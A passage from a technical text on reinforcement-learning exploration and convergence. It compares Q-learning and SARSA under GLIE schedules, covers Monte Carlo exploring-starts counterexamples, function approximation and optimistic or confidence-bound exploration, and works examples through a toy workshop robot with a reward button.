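In larger environments, even full randomness can be too slow. The course worksheet *Temporal Difference Methods for Control* (2023) includes an exercise to find a task with n states and two actions in which epsilon-greedy Q-learning, starting from zeros, needs on the order of 2^n episodes or more before it estimates a higher value for the better first action, whatever the step sizes. One such task is a corridor with a reward at the far end, where one action leads onwards and the other forfeits the reward. All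 the agent's estimates are zero until it first reaches the end, so if it breaks ties at random, it has to guess right at every step to get there. With 30 states, this takes about a billion episodes.

Chi gives a related result for Q-learning with a fixed learning policy. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps that the agent spends on the pair it tries least often. If the robot chooses between its actions with equal probability in both states, it presses on one step in six. If epsilon is 0.1 and the greedy actions are working and going back, it presses on one step in 420. In some environments μ is exponentially small.

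Agents can also learn well without meeting the GLIE conditions. Singh and colleagues list several successful systems that used purely greedy learning policies, including the best backgammon program of the time and systems for controlling elevators and scheduling space shuttle work.

### Checklist for a schedule or a training run

1. Check that the agent can get from every state to every other. If it cannot, the guarantee covers only the states to which it keeps returning.
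2. Find the smallest probability that the schedule gives any action on the n-th visit to a state, and add these up over all n. A probability proportional to 1/n passes and one proportional to 1/n² fails. A positive probability on every visit is not enough.
3. Check what the counter counts. If it counts all steps or all episodes, find the pair that takes the most exploratory choices in a row to reach and try. The probability of the whole sequence must have an infinite sum.
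4. Check that the probability of every action that is not greedy goes to zero. A constant epsilon, or one with a floor, fails this test. For Boltzmann exploration, β must go to infinity, but no faster than ln n(s)/C(s).
5. For a finite run, log how often the agent tried each pair. If the environment has too many pairs to log, at least count the tries of the actions that matter most, such as pressing the button. A schedule can pass the first four checks and still leave some of these counts at zero.

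## Choosing between SARSA and Q-learning

Q-learning does not need an exploration schedule that meets every GLIE condition. Its estimates converge to Q* even if the agent never becomes greedy, whereas SARSA's converge to Q* only if the agent becomes greedy in the limit. This difference comes from a single term in the update.

### The two updates

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r, arrives in state s′ and then takes action a′ there. The two methods update their estimate for the first action as follows:

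Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, b))

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′))

SARSA's target depends on the next action, a′, so the agent has to choose a′ before it can update. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the five values the update uses.

Suppose the workshop robot's estimates equal Q*, and the robot walks to the panel and randomly chooses to go back instead of pressing the button. Q-learning's target for walking is 0.9 × 26.3, or 23.7, so its estimate stays the same. SARSA's target is 0.9 × 21.3, or 19.2, so SARSA lowers its estimate for walking.

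If the agent always takes the greedy action, SARSA and Q-learning make the same updates, so a greedy SARSA robot can get stuck at its bench just as the greedy Q-learning robot can.

### Why SARSA converges under GLIE

SARSA's target equals Q-learning's target plus a gap:

γ (Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, b))

The gap is zero when the agent's next action is greedy and negative when its next action has a lower estimated value. Singh and colleagues treat SARSA as Q-learning with this gap added as a disturbance, and prove that the disturbance converges to zero.

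Under epsilon-greedy, the average gap is at most γε times the difference between the highest and lowest estimates in the next state. When the robot's estimates equal Q*, that difference is 5 at the panel. If epsilon is 0.1, the robot goes back with probability 0.05, so the average gap is 0.9 × 0.05 × 5, or about 0.23. If epsilon is 0.001, the average gap is about 0.002.

The convergence proof for Q-learning shrinks a bound D on the errors in stages, to γD, then γ²D and so on. With the disturbance, each stage changes the bound from D to γD + c, where c is the largest average gap from that time on. The bound then approaches c/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and c is 0.01. Under GLIE, the probability of non-greedy actions goes to zero, so c and the errors also go to zero.

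This argument is incomplete, because the differences between estimates might grow as fast as the probability shrinks, and then the gap would not vanish. Singh and colleagues rule this out by comparing SARSA with two imaginary learners that start with the same table and update the same pairs in the same order, using the same experience. One is ordinary Q-learning, and the other is a pessimistic version that uses the lowest estimate in the next state instead of the highest. SARSA's next-state estimate always lies between those two extremes, so its table stays between their tables. Both imaginary learners converge, which keeps SARSA's estimates bounded.

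In the workshop, the pessimistic learner's estimates converge to 1 for working, 0 for walking, 5 for pressing and 0 for going back. So SARSA's estimate for walking ends up between 0 and 23.7 under any learning policy that tries every state-action pair infinitely often. If the policy also becomes greedy in the limit, the estimate converges to 23.7.

In *8. Solution Sheet*, Döring, Ferdinand and Klein prove a variant that instead requires a finite sum for the products of each update's step size and the disturbance's average size at that update. With step sizes of 1/n and an epsilon of c/n, the products shrink like 1/n², so the condition holds. It can fail for the slower schedule ε = 1/ln t, because the guaranteed bound on the products shrinks only like 1/(n ln n) for a pair that the agent tries on a steady share of its steps, and the sum of these bounds is infinite. Singh and colleagues' proof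 covers this schedule too, since it only requires the gap to go to zero.

Neither proof extends easily to n-step SARSA, whose targets add up the rewards of n steps before using an estimate. Döring and colleagues try the same approach and find that the disturbance may not vanish even when every action is greedy, because the agent is greedy with respect to its current estimates and not Q*. Letting the equation follow the current greedy policy would remove the disturbance, but they then can't show that the equation describes a contraction, since two different tables may have different greedy policies. The proof is therefore incomplete, but this doesn't show that the method fails.

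### What each method needs

The table builds on the requirements in *Reinforcement Learning 3* and adds what happens when epsilon stays constant.

| | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates reach Q* | infinite visitation | infinite visitation, and greedy in the limit |
| The agent's own behaviour becomes optimal | infinite visitation, and greedy in the limit | infinite visitation, and greedy in the limit |
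| Estimates if epsilon stays constant | Q* | values of the best policy that keeps exploring at this rate |

*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* quantifies the trade-off between accurate estimates and good behaviour for a Q-learning agent that takes a random action with constant probability epsilon and otherwise uses a form of Boltzmann exploration. The paper bounds how far the agent's behaviour falls short of optimal. One term in the bound depends on the errors in the Q-table, and another depends on the exploration settings. More exploration reduces the errors faster but increases the second term, which does not shrink while the settings are fixed.

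Less exploration can make learning much slower. The analysis gives an upper bound on the number of steps needed, which grows with a high power of 1/ε. In the workshop the power is 6, so halving ε multiplies the bound's leading term by 64. Actual learning may slow down far less.

The same paper identifies a weakness in existing finite-time guarantees for SARSA. These guarantees assume that the learning policy changes only slightly when the estimates change slightly. A nearly greedy policy breaks this assumption, because a tiny change in two close estimates can change which action is greedy. SARSA's estimates reach Q* only if its policy can come arbitrarily close to greedy, so these guarantees do not establish convergence to Q*.

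### Exploration that never fades

With a constant epsilon, SARSA's gap never vanishes, so its estimates generally converge to something other than Q*. Singh and colleagues identify this limit for a class of learning policies they call "restricted rank-based randomized". Such a policy ranks the actions in a state by their current estimates and takes the i-th ranked action with a fixed probability T(i), where a better rank never has a lower probability. Epsilon-greedy with a constant epsilon belongs to this class because, with m actions, it takes the top-ranked one with probability 1 − ε + ε/m and each of the others with probability ε/m.

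If every rank has a positive probability and the environment is communicating, SARSA converges to the unique solution of

Q̄(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ T(i) Q̄ᵢ(s′)

where Q̄ᵢ(s′) is the i-th highest value in state s′. The formula is the Bellman optimality equation with a weighted average in place of the maximum. Changing every entry of a table by at most some amount cannot change its i-th highest value by more than that amount, and the same is true of an average with fixed weights. The equation therefore still describes a contraction.

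Singh and colleagues also prove that ranking actions by Q̄ is optimal for an agent that must use these probabilities. They construct a second environment in which each action is a ranking of the original actions. When the agent chooses a ranking, it draws one of the original actions with the probabilities T(i). The best ranking gives higher probabilities to actions with higher values. SARSA's learning policy ranks actions this way, but Q-learning ranks them by Q* and can miss the best policy that uses these probabilities.

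In the workshop with epsilon at 0.1, SARSA's estimates converge to 22.2 for walking and 20.9 for working, below their Q* values of 23.7 and 22.3. Walking remains the better action at every value of epsilon, even when the robot chooses entirely at random. The worst random action at the panel only wastes a step, so permanent exploration doesn't keep a SARSA robot away from the button.

The result does not cover Boltzmann exploration with a constant β, where an action's probability depends on the size of its estimate as well as its rank. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, ran SARSA with β = 16.55 in an environment with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. The estimates never settled, because the equation for their limit has two solutions in this environment and the random updates kept moving the estimates between them.

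This can happen because raising an estimate also raises its weight in the Boltzmann average. With β at 1 and estimates of 2 and 0, the average is 1.76. Raising the higher estimate by 0.5 raises the average by about 0.55, so the average can enlarge differences between tables. Asadi and Littman used a constant step size of 0.1, which would have caused some fluctuation anyway, but not two separate solutions. They propose adjusting β in each state so that the average equals a quantity they call mellowmax, which cannot enlarge differences. The limit equation then has a single solution.

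Singh and colleagues call their own result for permanent exploration "somewhat self-contradictory". The theorem requires step sizes that shrink to zero, so in the limit the agent still explores but can no longer learn from what it finds. Suppose the robot has pressed the button 10,000 times, with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, when someone disconnects the button. Even if the other estimates stayed the same, the robot would need another 10,000 presses before its estimate for pressing the button moved halfway to the new value. Constant step sizes avoid this problem, but the estimates then keep fluctuating randomly.

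### When exploration changes the best action

Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference between the methods with a deterministic environment that has three states, two actions, l and r, and a discount factor of 0.9. Without exploration, r is the better action in state y, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for l. (The paper's text prints r for both values, but its figure shows 74.9 belongs to l.) Choosing r in y exposes the agent to state z, where r is a bad choice. An agent that never explores avoids r in z, but one that explores sometimes takes it.

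If the agent explores 50% of the time, r in state y is worth 58.6 and l is worth 58.8, so l becomes the better action. Exploration lowers the value of r by 17.2 and of l by 16.1, and this difference of 1.1 exceeds r's original advantage of 0.9. Singh and colleagues credit the observation that exploration can change the best action partly to John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*.

An example in *Worksheet #7* (2025) has a much larger reversal and is easy to work out by hand. The agent starts in state B. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to C, and action 2 gives 0 and leads to D. At C the agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 2, and at D between 4 and −100. The episode then ends, and rewards are not discounted.

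Without mistakes, action 1 in state B is worth 1 + 2 = 3, and action 2 is worth 4. With epsilon at 0.1, the agent takes the wrong action at C or D with probability 0.05, so action 1 is worth 2.95 and action 2 is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2. Q-learning learns the values 3 and 4, which favor action 2. If it continues to explore at this rate, its return averages about −1 per episode. SARSA's values favor action 1, and its return averages about 2.7 per episode. SARSA's values favor action 2 only when epsilon is below about 0.02.

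The best-known comparison uses the cliff-walking task, on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, while a step onto the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The code in *Numerical Computing with Python* sets epsilon to 0.1 and the step size to 0.5, and does not discount rewards.

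Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps. At the start and on each of the ten squares above the cliff, exploration takes the agent over the edge with probability 0.025. About 24% of attempts along this route end in a fall, which raises the average total penalty per episode from 13 to about 50.

SARSA typically learns to climb to the top row first, a route of 17 steps. With exploration, the average return on this route is about −22. The second row from the top is slightly better for an agent that explores at this rate, with a route of 15 steps and an average return of about −21. With shrinking step sizes, SARSA should settle on that route. With a constant step size of 0.5, a single fall moves an estimate halfway to a very low target, which probably pushes SARSA further from the edge than the average return justifies.

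If exploration stops after training, the order reverses, and Q-learning's route takes 13 steps while SARSA's takes 17. Q-learning is therefore better when mistakes during training do little harm, as in a simulator, and the finished agent will not explore. It can also learn the optimal values from another agent's experience, provided that experience covers every state-action pair. SARSA is better when mistakes during learning are harmful, or when the agent will keep exploring in use. Under a GLIE schedule, both methods converge to the same limit, so the choice affects only how much reward the agent collects while learning and how quickly it converges.

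### A reward button next to a hazard

Adding a reset switch next to the button makes the panel risky to be near. The switch takes 100 off the reward counter and returns the robot to the workshop. With epsilon at 0.1 and three actions at the panel, the robot hits the switch through random exploration on about one visit in 30. The table shows the values the estimates converge to if epsilon stays at 0.1.

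| State and action | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop, work | 22.3 | 9.7 |
| Workshop, walk | 23.7 | 9.0 |
| Panel, press | 26.3 | 13.7 |
| Panel, back | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Panel, switch | −78.7 | −91.3 |

The switch doesn't affect Q-learning's other estimates, because they are calculated as if the robot will never touch it. A Q-learning robot therefore keeps walking to the panel, and it hits the switch often enough that its behaviour is worth only 6.4. The SARSA robot chooses to work instead, and its behaviour is worth 9.7.

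With SARSA, the robot has learned to avoid the panel, but pressing the button is still its highest-valued action there. When a random step takes it to the panel, it presses the button 93% of the time. Walking there has a low value because the robot is unreliable near the switch, regardless of whether its builders approve of pressing. A SARSA learner would avoid a useful tool next to the same switch for the same reason.

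The outcome depends on how exploration ends. If the builders switch exploration off abruptly, the SARSA robot stays at its bench, even if it keeps learning. Its estimate for working rises from 9.7 to 10, while its estimate for walking stays at 9.0 because it never walks again. The Q-learning robot, no longer at risk of hitting the switch, presses the button on every other step.

If epsilon instead shrinks gradually under a GLIE schedule, the SARSA robot keeps testing the panel but has accidents there less and less often. Once epsilon is below about 0.08, walking is worth more than working. The robot's estimates may take a very long time to reflect this, but with probability one it eventually goes back to pressing the button.

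## Checking for cases where infinite visits do not bring convergence

The tabular convergence guarantees for Q-learning and SARSA require more than infinite visitation. The targets must also be closer to Q* on average than the estimates used to compute them, up to an error that vanishes under GLIE, and the table must store a separate value for each state-action pair. If a method lacks either property, an agent can try every action in every state infinitely often and still not learn the best policy. It therefore helps to check what a new method's targets estimate and whether its value estimates share parameters.

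### Learning from whole episodes

Monte Carlo methods wait until an episode ends and use its return, the discounted sum of the rewards received, as the target. In Monte Carlo Exploring Starts, every episode begins with a randomly chosen state-action pair. The agent takes that action and then follows the greedy policy for its current estimates until the episode ends. The initial-visit version updates only the starting pair, while the first-visit version updates every pair in the episode, using the return from each pair's first occurrence onwards.

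The random starts replace random actions during the episode. They ensure infinite visitation if every pair's chance of starting an episode never falls below some fixed positive value. Oliviers and Vinnicombe point out in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) that a chance that stays positive but shrinks too fast is not enough, as is also true of exploration schedules.

The method's targets are returns, which contain no estimates, but they measure the value of the policy the agent is currently following, and that policy changes whenever another action becomes greedy. A change in one state can shift the targets in many others, and nothing guarantees that the new targets are closer to Q*. The incomplete proof for n-step SARSA in the previous section has the same problem.

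Richard Sutton wrote in 1999 that it was hard to imagine a method "simpler or more likely to converge" than Monte Carlo Exploring Starts, and that there was little hope for control methods that use longer returns without an answer to whether it converges. *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts* (2020) notes that Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the method's convergence "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning".

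Several special cases do have convergence proofs. In *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, Wang and Ross (2020) prove convergence for environments in which an optimal policy never returns to a state within an episode, such as Blackjack and cliff walking. Other proofs cover discount factors below 1/2, or starts that are uniform over all state-action pairs. In the workshop, the best policy keeps returning to the same two states and the discount factor is 0.9, so uniform starts or some substitute for them are needed.

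### How the workshop robot can get stuck

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed in the 1990s that initial-visit updates can fail if most episodes start with a non-greedy action. This can happen in the workshop. Suppose we replace the discounting with a 10% chance that each step ends the episode, which leaves all expected values unchanged. Suppose also that the robot has learned to press the button whenever it is at the panel. When an episode starts in the workshop, the robot first takes the greedy action with probability 10% and the other action with probability 90%. All pairs use the same shrinking step sizes.

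Walking is always the better first action. If the robot otherwise works, walking first is worth 12.6 and working first is worth 10. If it otherwise walks, the values are 23.7 and 22.3. But suppose both estimates are near 12.6, with walking slightly ahead. Most episodes then start with working, and they return 22.3 on average because the robot goes on to walk and press. The estimate for working soon overtakes the one for walking. Most episodes then start with walking, but they return only 12.6 on average because the robot presses once and then works.

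The updates cancel on average when both estimates are about 12.6, and small deviations from this tie correct themselves. Working is then the greedy action in about 97% of episodes. Unless noise pushes the estimates away early on, they stay near this tie, even though the robot tries all four actions infinitely often.

### A counterexample that favours greedy actions

*Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) gives an environment in which initial-visit updates fail even though the starts favour greedy actions. The failure therefore doesn't depend on starting most episodes with the action that looks worse, which few people would do deliberately.

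Three states form a ring. In each state, moving gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to the next state, while staying gives 0 and leaves it in place. Every action ends the episode with probability 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Always moving is optimal and has a value of 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26. Staying once and then always moving has a value of 0.81 × 5.26, or 4.26.

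The starts depend on the current greedy policy, and they move the bad choice backwards round the ring. Suppose staying is greedy only in state 1. Moving from state 3 is then worth just 1, because it leads to state 1, where the agent gets stuck. Forty percent of episodes start by moving from state 3, which lowers the estimate for that action until staying looks better there. Another 40% start by moving from state 2, and 20% start by staying in state 2.

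Staying is now greedy in states 1 and 3. From this point, all episodes start by staying in state 1, which returns 0, until moving looks better there. The agent then stays only in state 3. By the same procedure, the only state where it stays later becomes state 2, and then state 1 again. The agent passes through six policies, none of them optimal.

To meet the exploring-starts condition, Oliviers and Vinnicombe start one episode in ten with a pair chosen uniformly at random, so each of the six pairs starts at least one episode in 60 on average. If the agent reaches the optimal policy, or the policy of staying in every state, all episodes then start with a uniformly random pair. They simulated this with sample-average step sizes (1/n for a pair's n-th update). From one set of initial estimates, 99.6% of runs converged to a point where all six estimates are about 1.615, less than a third of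 the optimal value of moving. The other 0.4% reached the optimal values.

In these runs, the agent often finds the optimal policy but does not keep it because of the step sizes. While the agent cycles through the six policies, it updates the estimate for moving more often than the estimate for staying in each state, so the step size for moving becomes smaller. Suppose moving has had 2,000 updates in some state and staying 1,000, with both estimates at 1.615. Under the optimal policy, one more update raises the estimate for moving by about (5.26 − 1.615)/2,000, or 0.0018, and the estimate for staying by (4.26 − 1.615)/1,000, or 0.0026. Since uniform starts update both equally often, the estimate for staying rises faster and staying becomes greedy again. With these values, this happens whenever moving has had more than about 1.4 times as many updates as staying.

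### Dividing the step size by the action's probability

Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that initial-visit updates converge to the optimal values if the step size for the starting pair is

α_k / g_k(a | s)

where α_k is a base step size for episode k and g_k(a | s) is the probability that an episode starting in state s starts with action a. An action that the agent starts with half as often gets steps twice as large, so that on average all actions in a state move towards their targets at the same rate. In the workshop, the estimate for walking would then gain on the one for working whichever of them is greedy, because its target is higher by 2.6 or by 1.4.

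The same reasoning works in general. If the rates are equal, an action can overtake the greedy one on average only if it has a higher value under the current policy, and switching to such an action improves the policy. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so without noise the improvements end at an optimal one. With noise, some changes make the policy worse, but the proof shows that each change has at least a fixed positive probability of being an improvement. With probability one, the agent therefore eventually reaches the optimal policy through an unbroken series of improvements and stays there.

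The theorem has these conditions:

- The learner is tabular and updates only the starting pair.
- Either the discount factor is below 1 or every episode is certain to end.
- Each pair has at least some fixed probability of starting each episode.
- When actions tie for the highest estimate, each has at least some fixed probability of becoming the greedy choice.
- The base step sizes are the same for all pairs, never increase, and satisfy the usual conditions on their sum and the sum of their squares. They must also not drop too abruptly, which c/k, for example, satisfies.

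Earlier corrections divided by the probability that an episode starts with a given state-action pair, which requires knowing how often episodes start in each state. The new correction needs only the probabilities of the actions within a state. Oliviers and Vinnicombe illustrate the difference with chess, which has about 10^45 board layouts but only tens of legal moves in each.

### What is known about first-visit updates

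Sutton's remark concerned first-visit updates with sample averages, for which there is neither a general convergence proof nor a proof of failure. In this version, each episode updates the pairs along the agent's path as well as the starting pair, so choosing the starting pairs gives less control over which estimates change.

Oliviers and Vinnicombe first analysed a ring of 13 states without noise, replacing each random update with its average. They chose the starts so that the greedy policy cycles through 26 suboptimal policies. In this averaged process, the estimates provably approach 1.971, about 4% below the optimal value of 2.050.

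Random returns could still push a real learner out of the cycle, so they also ran 40,000 simulations of a billion steps each. Each simulation started with update counts as if the learner had already updated "stay" M times in each state and "move" about 2M times, with M between 3,000 and 12,000. The share of runs that escaped was roughly (2,200/M)^5.4, which is 19% at M = 3,000 and 0.01% at M = 12,000. They extended a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps, and none escaped. This is strong evidence that first-visit updates can stay suboptimal forever, but a proof would have to rule out escapes after any number of steps. Because the simulations started late, they also don't show how often a learner that begins from scratch would become trapped.

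### When estimates share parameters

Large problems have too many state-action pairs for a table, so learners use function approximation, which computes all the estimates from a smaller set of adjustable numbers. An update for one pair then changes the estimates for others.

Suppose the workshop robot ignores which state it is in and keeps one shared value for working and pressing, and another for walking and going back. With epsilon at 0.1, Q-learning brings these to about 11.9 and 10.7. The greedy choice in the workshop is therefore to work, even though the robot keeps pressing the button forever, on about one step in 22. Its many steps of work hold the first value well below 26.3, the value of pressing in Q*. More experience cannot help, because the best policy needs walking to have the higher value in the workshop and pressing to have the higher value at the panel, and the same two values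 apply in both places.

A richer set of parameters would fix this robot's failure, but not every failure of this kind. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, studied linear function approximation, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the pair. Their environment had two states and two actions, and their features could represent Q* exactly. They ran a Q-learning variant three times from the same initial weights, close to the optimal policy. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a worse one, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal policies.

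To explain this, they divide the space of possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the average update pulls the weights towards a fixed point. If that point lies inside the region, the weights can settle there, even if the policy is poor. If two neighbouring regions each have their fixed point on the other side of their shared border, the updates pull the weights back to the border from both sides. The weights then slide along the border until the two pulls cancel. The weights converge, but the greedy policy keeps switching, much as in the Monte Carlo examples.

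In another of their environments, the weights reliably converge to a point whose greedy policy is the worst of the four deterministic policies. Epsilon is constant in these examples, so a lack of exploration is not the cause. Tabular Q-learning does not get stuck at such points, because its average updates always move the estimates towards Q*.

Gordon (2000) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that SARSA's weights at least stay bounded under linear function approximation, provided its epsilon-greedy policy changes only between episodes. During an episode, SARSA moves towards the fixed point for the current policy. There are finitely many epsilon-greedy policies, so all their fixed points lie within some bounded region, and the weights approach that region with probability one. Linear Q-learning, by contrast, can diverge. Gordon warns that the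 bound for SARSA is too loose to give much reason to think the resulting estimates are useful.

### Smooth policies and the conflict with GLIE

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that linear SARSA converges to a single point in finite environments if the learning policy is smooth enough and gives every action at least a fixed minimum probability. Smooth here means that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the action probabilities. Epsilon-greedy is not smooth in this sense.

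This requirement conflicts with GLIE, as does the similar requirement in the finite-time guarantees for SARSA. As exploration fades, the policy loses the smoothness and minimum probabilities that the proof requires, so Melo and colleagues see little hope of extending their result to vanishing exploration. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so SARSA may still converge when they do not hold.

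The required smoothness can also make the agent's behaviour almost random, as Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023) point out in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*. They discuss Boltzmann exploration mixed with random actions, where a smaller β makes the policy smoother. With β at 0.05, for example, a workshop robot that knew Q* would walk with a probability of only about 52%. They prove that without the smoothness limit, SARSA approaches a bounded region if the algorithm also resets any weights that grow too large, but this region is small only if the rewards are small.

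For linear Q-learning with a fixed learning policy, a corrected version of the paper by Melo and colleagues gives a convergence condition that they expect to hold only rarely in practice. If the features have the same size for all actions, the condition requires a discount factor below about 0.71.

### Improving the policy without making it greedy

Many current methods shift probability towards better actions in small steps instead of switching outright to the greedy action. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2024) proves that improving the policy at every step does not guarantee convergence to an optimal policy, even when the agent knows the exact value of each policy. If the robot starts by pressing the button on half its visits to the panel and raises this probability by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, every step improves the policy, but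 the probability never exceeds 0.7.

A necessary condition is that the improvement rule, applied again and again to fixed estimates, makes the policy greedy in the limit. This is still not sufficient, because the estimates change during learning and two actions may keep swapping ranks. Oren and colleagues identify two stronger conditions, either of which is sufficient:

- For any given set of estimates, each application raises the policy's expected estimated value by at least a fixed amount, unless the result is already greedy.
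- Whenever the estimates converge, the policy becomes greedy with respect to their limit, even if the estimates keep changing along the way.

The condition on converging estimates closely resembles the greedy half of GLIE. The convergence theorem covers problems with a fixed maximum number of steps. It assumes the exploration half of GLIE, because it requires the algorithm to update every state-action pair in every round.

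*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition on converging estimates to a rule that multiplies each action's probability by e^(A/η) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A is the action's estimated advantage over the policy's average, and η is larger for actions with more uncertain estimates. The paper proves that the policy becomes optimal with probability one if the errors in the estimates are independent from round to round and shrink to zero. An agent that learns by acting would need ever more data on every action to meet that requirement.

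The theorem also requires the initial policy to give every action a positive probability. Pressing is worth 5 more than going back under any policy, so with accurate estimates and η at 1, one update raises the probability of pressing from 1% to about 60%. If the probability starts at zero, it stays there however high the estimate for pressing is, because each update multiplies the current probability.

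## Making an agent seek out untried actions

Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration reach untried actions by chance. Directed exploration instead tracks what the agent has rarely tried and steers the agent toward it. Most directed methods rely on optimism in the face of uncertainty: the agent assigns high values to whatever it knows little about, then acts greedily on those values. If an untried action is as good as assumed, the agent earns the reward. If not, the agent lowers its estimate after trying the action and turns to something else. An optimistic agent starts with overestimates because, unlike underestimates, they tend to be corrected as it acts.

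### High initial values

No reward in the workshop exceeds 5, so no Q-value can exceed 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50. Suppose all four of the robot's estimates start at 50 and the robot always takes the greedy action. Nothing in the workshop is random, so the robot can safely use a step size of 1, which replaces each old estimate with its target. The table shows the first steps if the robot breaks ties in favor of working and going back, the choices that delay pressing the button longest.

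| Step | Estimates the robot compares | Action | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | work 50, walk 50 | work | 46 |
| 2 | work 46, walk 50 | walk | 45 |
| 3 | press 50, back 50 | back | 41.4 |
| 4 | work 46, walk 45 | work | 42.4 |
| 5 | work 42.4, walk 45 | walk | 45 |
| 6 | press 50, back 41.4 | press | 45.5 |

Working loses value each time the robot tries it. Walking stays at 45 on the second trip because it leads to an action that still has its initial value of 50. The robot presses the button by the sixth step, no matter how ties are broken. In contrast, the greedy robot whose values started at zero ended up working forever in five out of six runs.

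If this run continues, the robot works 11 times and goes back 4 times in total. It takes the last of these actions at step 73 and then only walks and presses. Its final estimates for working and going back are 22.6 and 22.0, slightly above the true values of 22.3 and 21.3. They don't need to be more accurate, because the better actions are worth 23.7 and 26.3.

Random rewards make this harder, since a few unlucky results can pull a good action's estimate below that of a worse one. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, solve this by starting the estimates even higher. They choose a number of tries T large enough for averages to be reliable, and set the initial values so that no estimate can fall below the largest possible value during an action's first T tries. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the initial value still has a weight of 1/(T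 + 1) after T tries, so protecting 20 tries in the workshop would require initial estimates of 50 × 21, or 1,050. With a chosen probability, such as 99%, the greedy learner then behaves nearly optimally from some time onwards, though the theorem doesn't limit the number of poor steps before that.

The method also depends on the largest reward the builders consider possible. Suppose they assume it is 1, the most the task gives, and start every estimate at 10. The estimate for working stays at 10, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the robot breaks ties at random, it soon walks to the panel once, which lowers the estimate for walking to 9. After that visit it always chooses to work, even if it pressed the button while it was there.

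### Crossing a chain of states

Directed exploration helps most when the agent has to make several unusual choices in a row. An example is a chain of 10 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent to the next state or, in the last state, gives a reward of 1. The wrong action gives a reward of 0.01 and ends the episode.

Suppose the greedy action is the wrong one in all ten states and epsilon is 0.1. The agent takes the right action with probability 0.05 in each state, so an attempt crosses the chain with probability 0.05 to the power of 10, or about one in 10 trillion. Each additional state multiplies the average wait by 20. Choosing entirely at random would be faster, but the wait would still double with each state, as in the corridor described earlier.

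A greedy learner with a step size of 1 and initial values of 1 crosses the chain by its eleventh attempt. After it takes the wrong action in a state, its estimate for that action is 0.01, while its estimate for the right action never falls below about 0.39, the final reward discounted back to the first state. It therefore makes each mistake at most once, so at most ten attempts fail. Each extra state raises the maximum number of failures by one, instead of multiplying the wait by 20.

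### Confidence bounds for a single state

A bandit problem has only one state, and each action, or arm, pays a random reward with an unknown average. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse a rule called UCB1 for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent plays each arm once and from then on plays the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

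where n is the number of plays so far and nⱼ is the number of plays of arm j. This sum is an upper confidence bound, meaning that the arm's true average is very unlikely to be higher. Playing an arm shrinks its bonus. Neglecting it lets the bonus grow again, because ln n keeps increasing.

The usual measure is regret, the expected reward lost by not always playing the best arm. If an arm's average reward is Δ below the best arm's, UCB1 is expected to play it at most about 8 ln n/Δ² times in n plays. For two arms with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is about 9,200 of the first 100,000 plays and 16,600 of the first billion. An agent with epsilon fixed at 0.1 is expected to play the worse arm at least 5% of the time, or at least 50 million times in a billion plays.

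UCB1 never stops playing the worse arm, so it satisfies infinite visitation without random choices. Even-Dar and Mansour get a similar result for Q-learning by giving each action a bonus that grows while the agent neglects it and drops to zero when the agent takes it. The agent then tries every state-action pair infinitely often, and the share of visits on which it takes a worse action goes to zero.

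Random exploration can compete with other methods when there is only one state. In experiments by Auer and colleagues on seven reward distributions, epsilon-greedy with epsilon proportional to 1/n almost always performed best when well tuned. Its performance deteriorated quickly when poorly tuned, and their theorem for it requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best arms.

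### Known and unknown states

When there are many states, the agent needs to plan a route to actions it has not tried. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presents an algorithm that does this, called E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"). E3 classes a state as known once the agent has tried every action there a set number of times, enough to estimate the rewards and transitions accurately. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. In the workshop, this rule alone leads to a button press by the sixth step.

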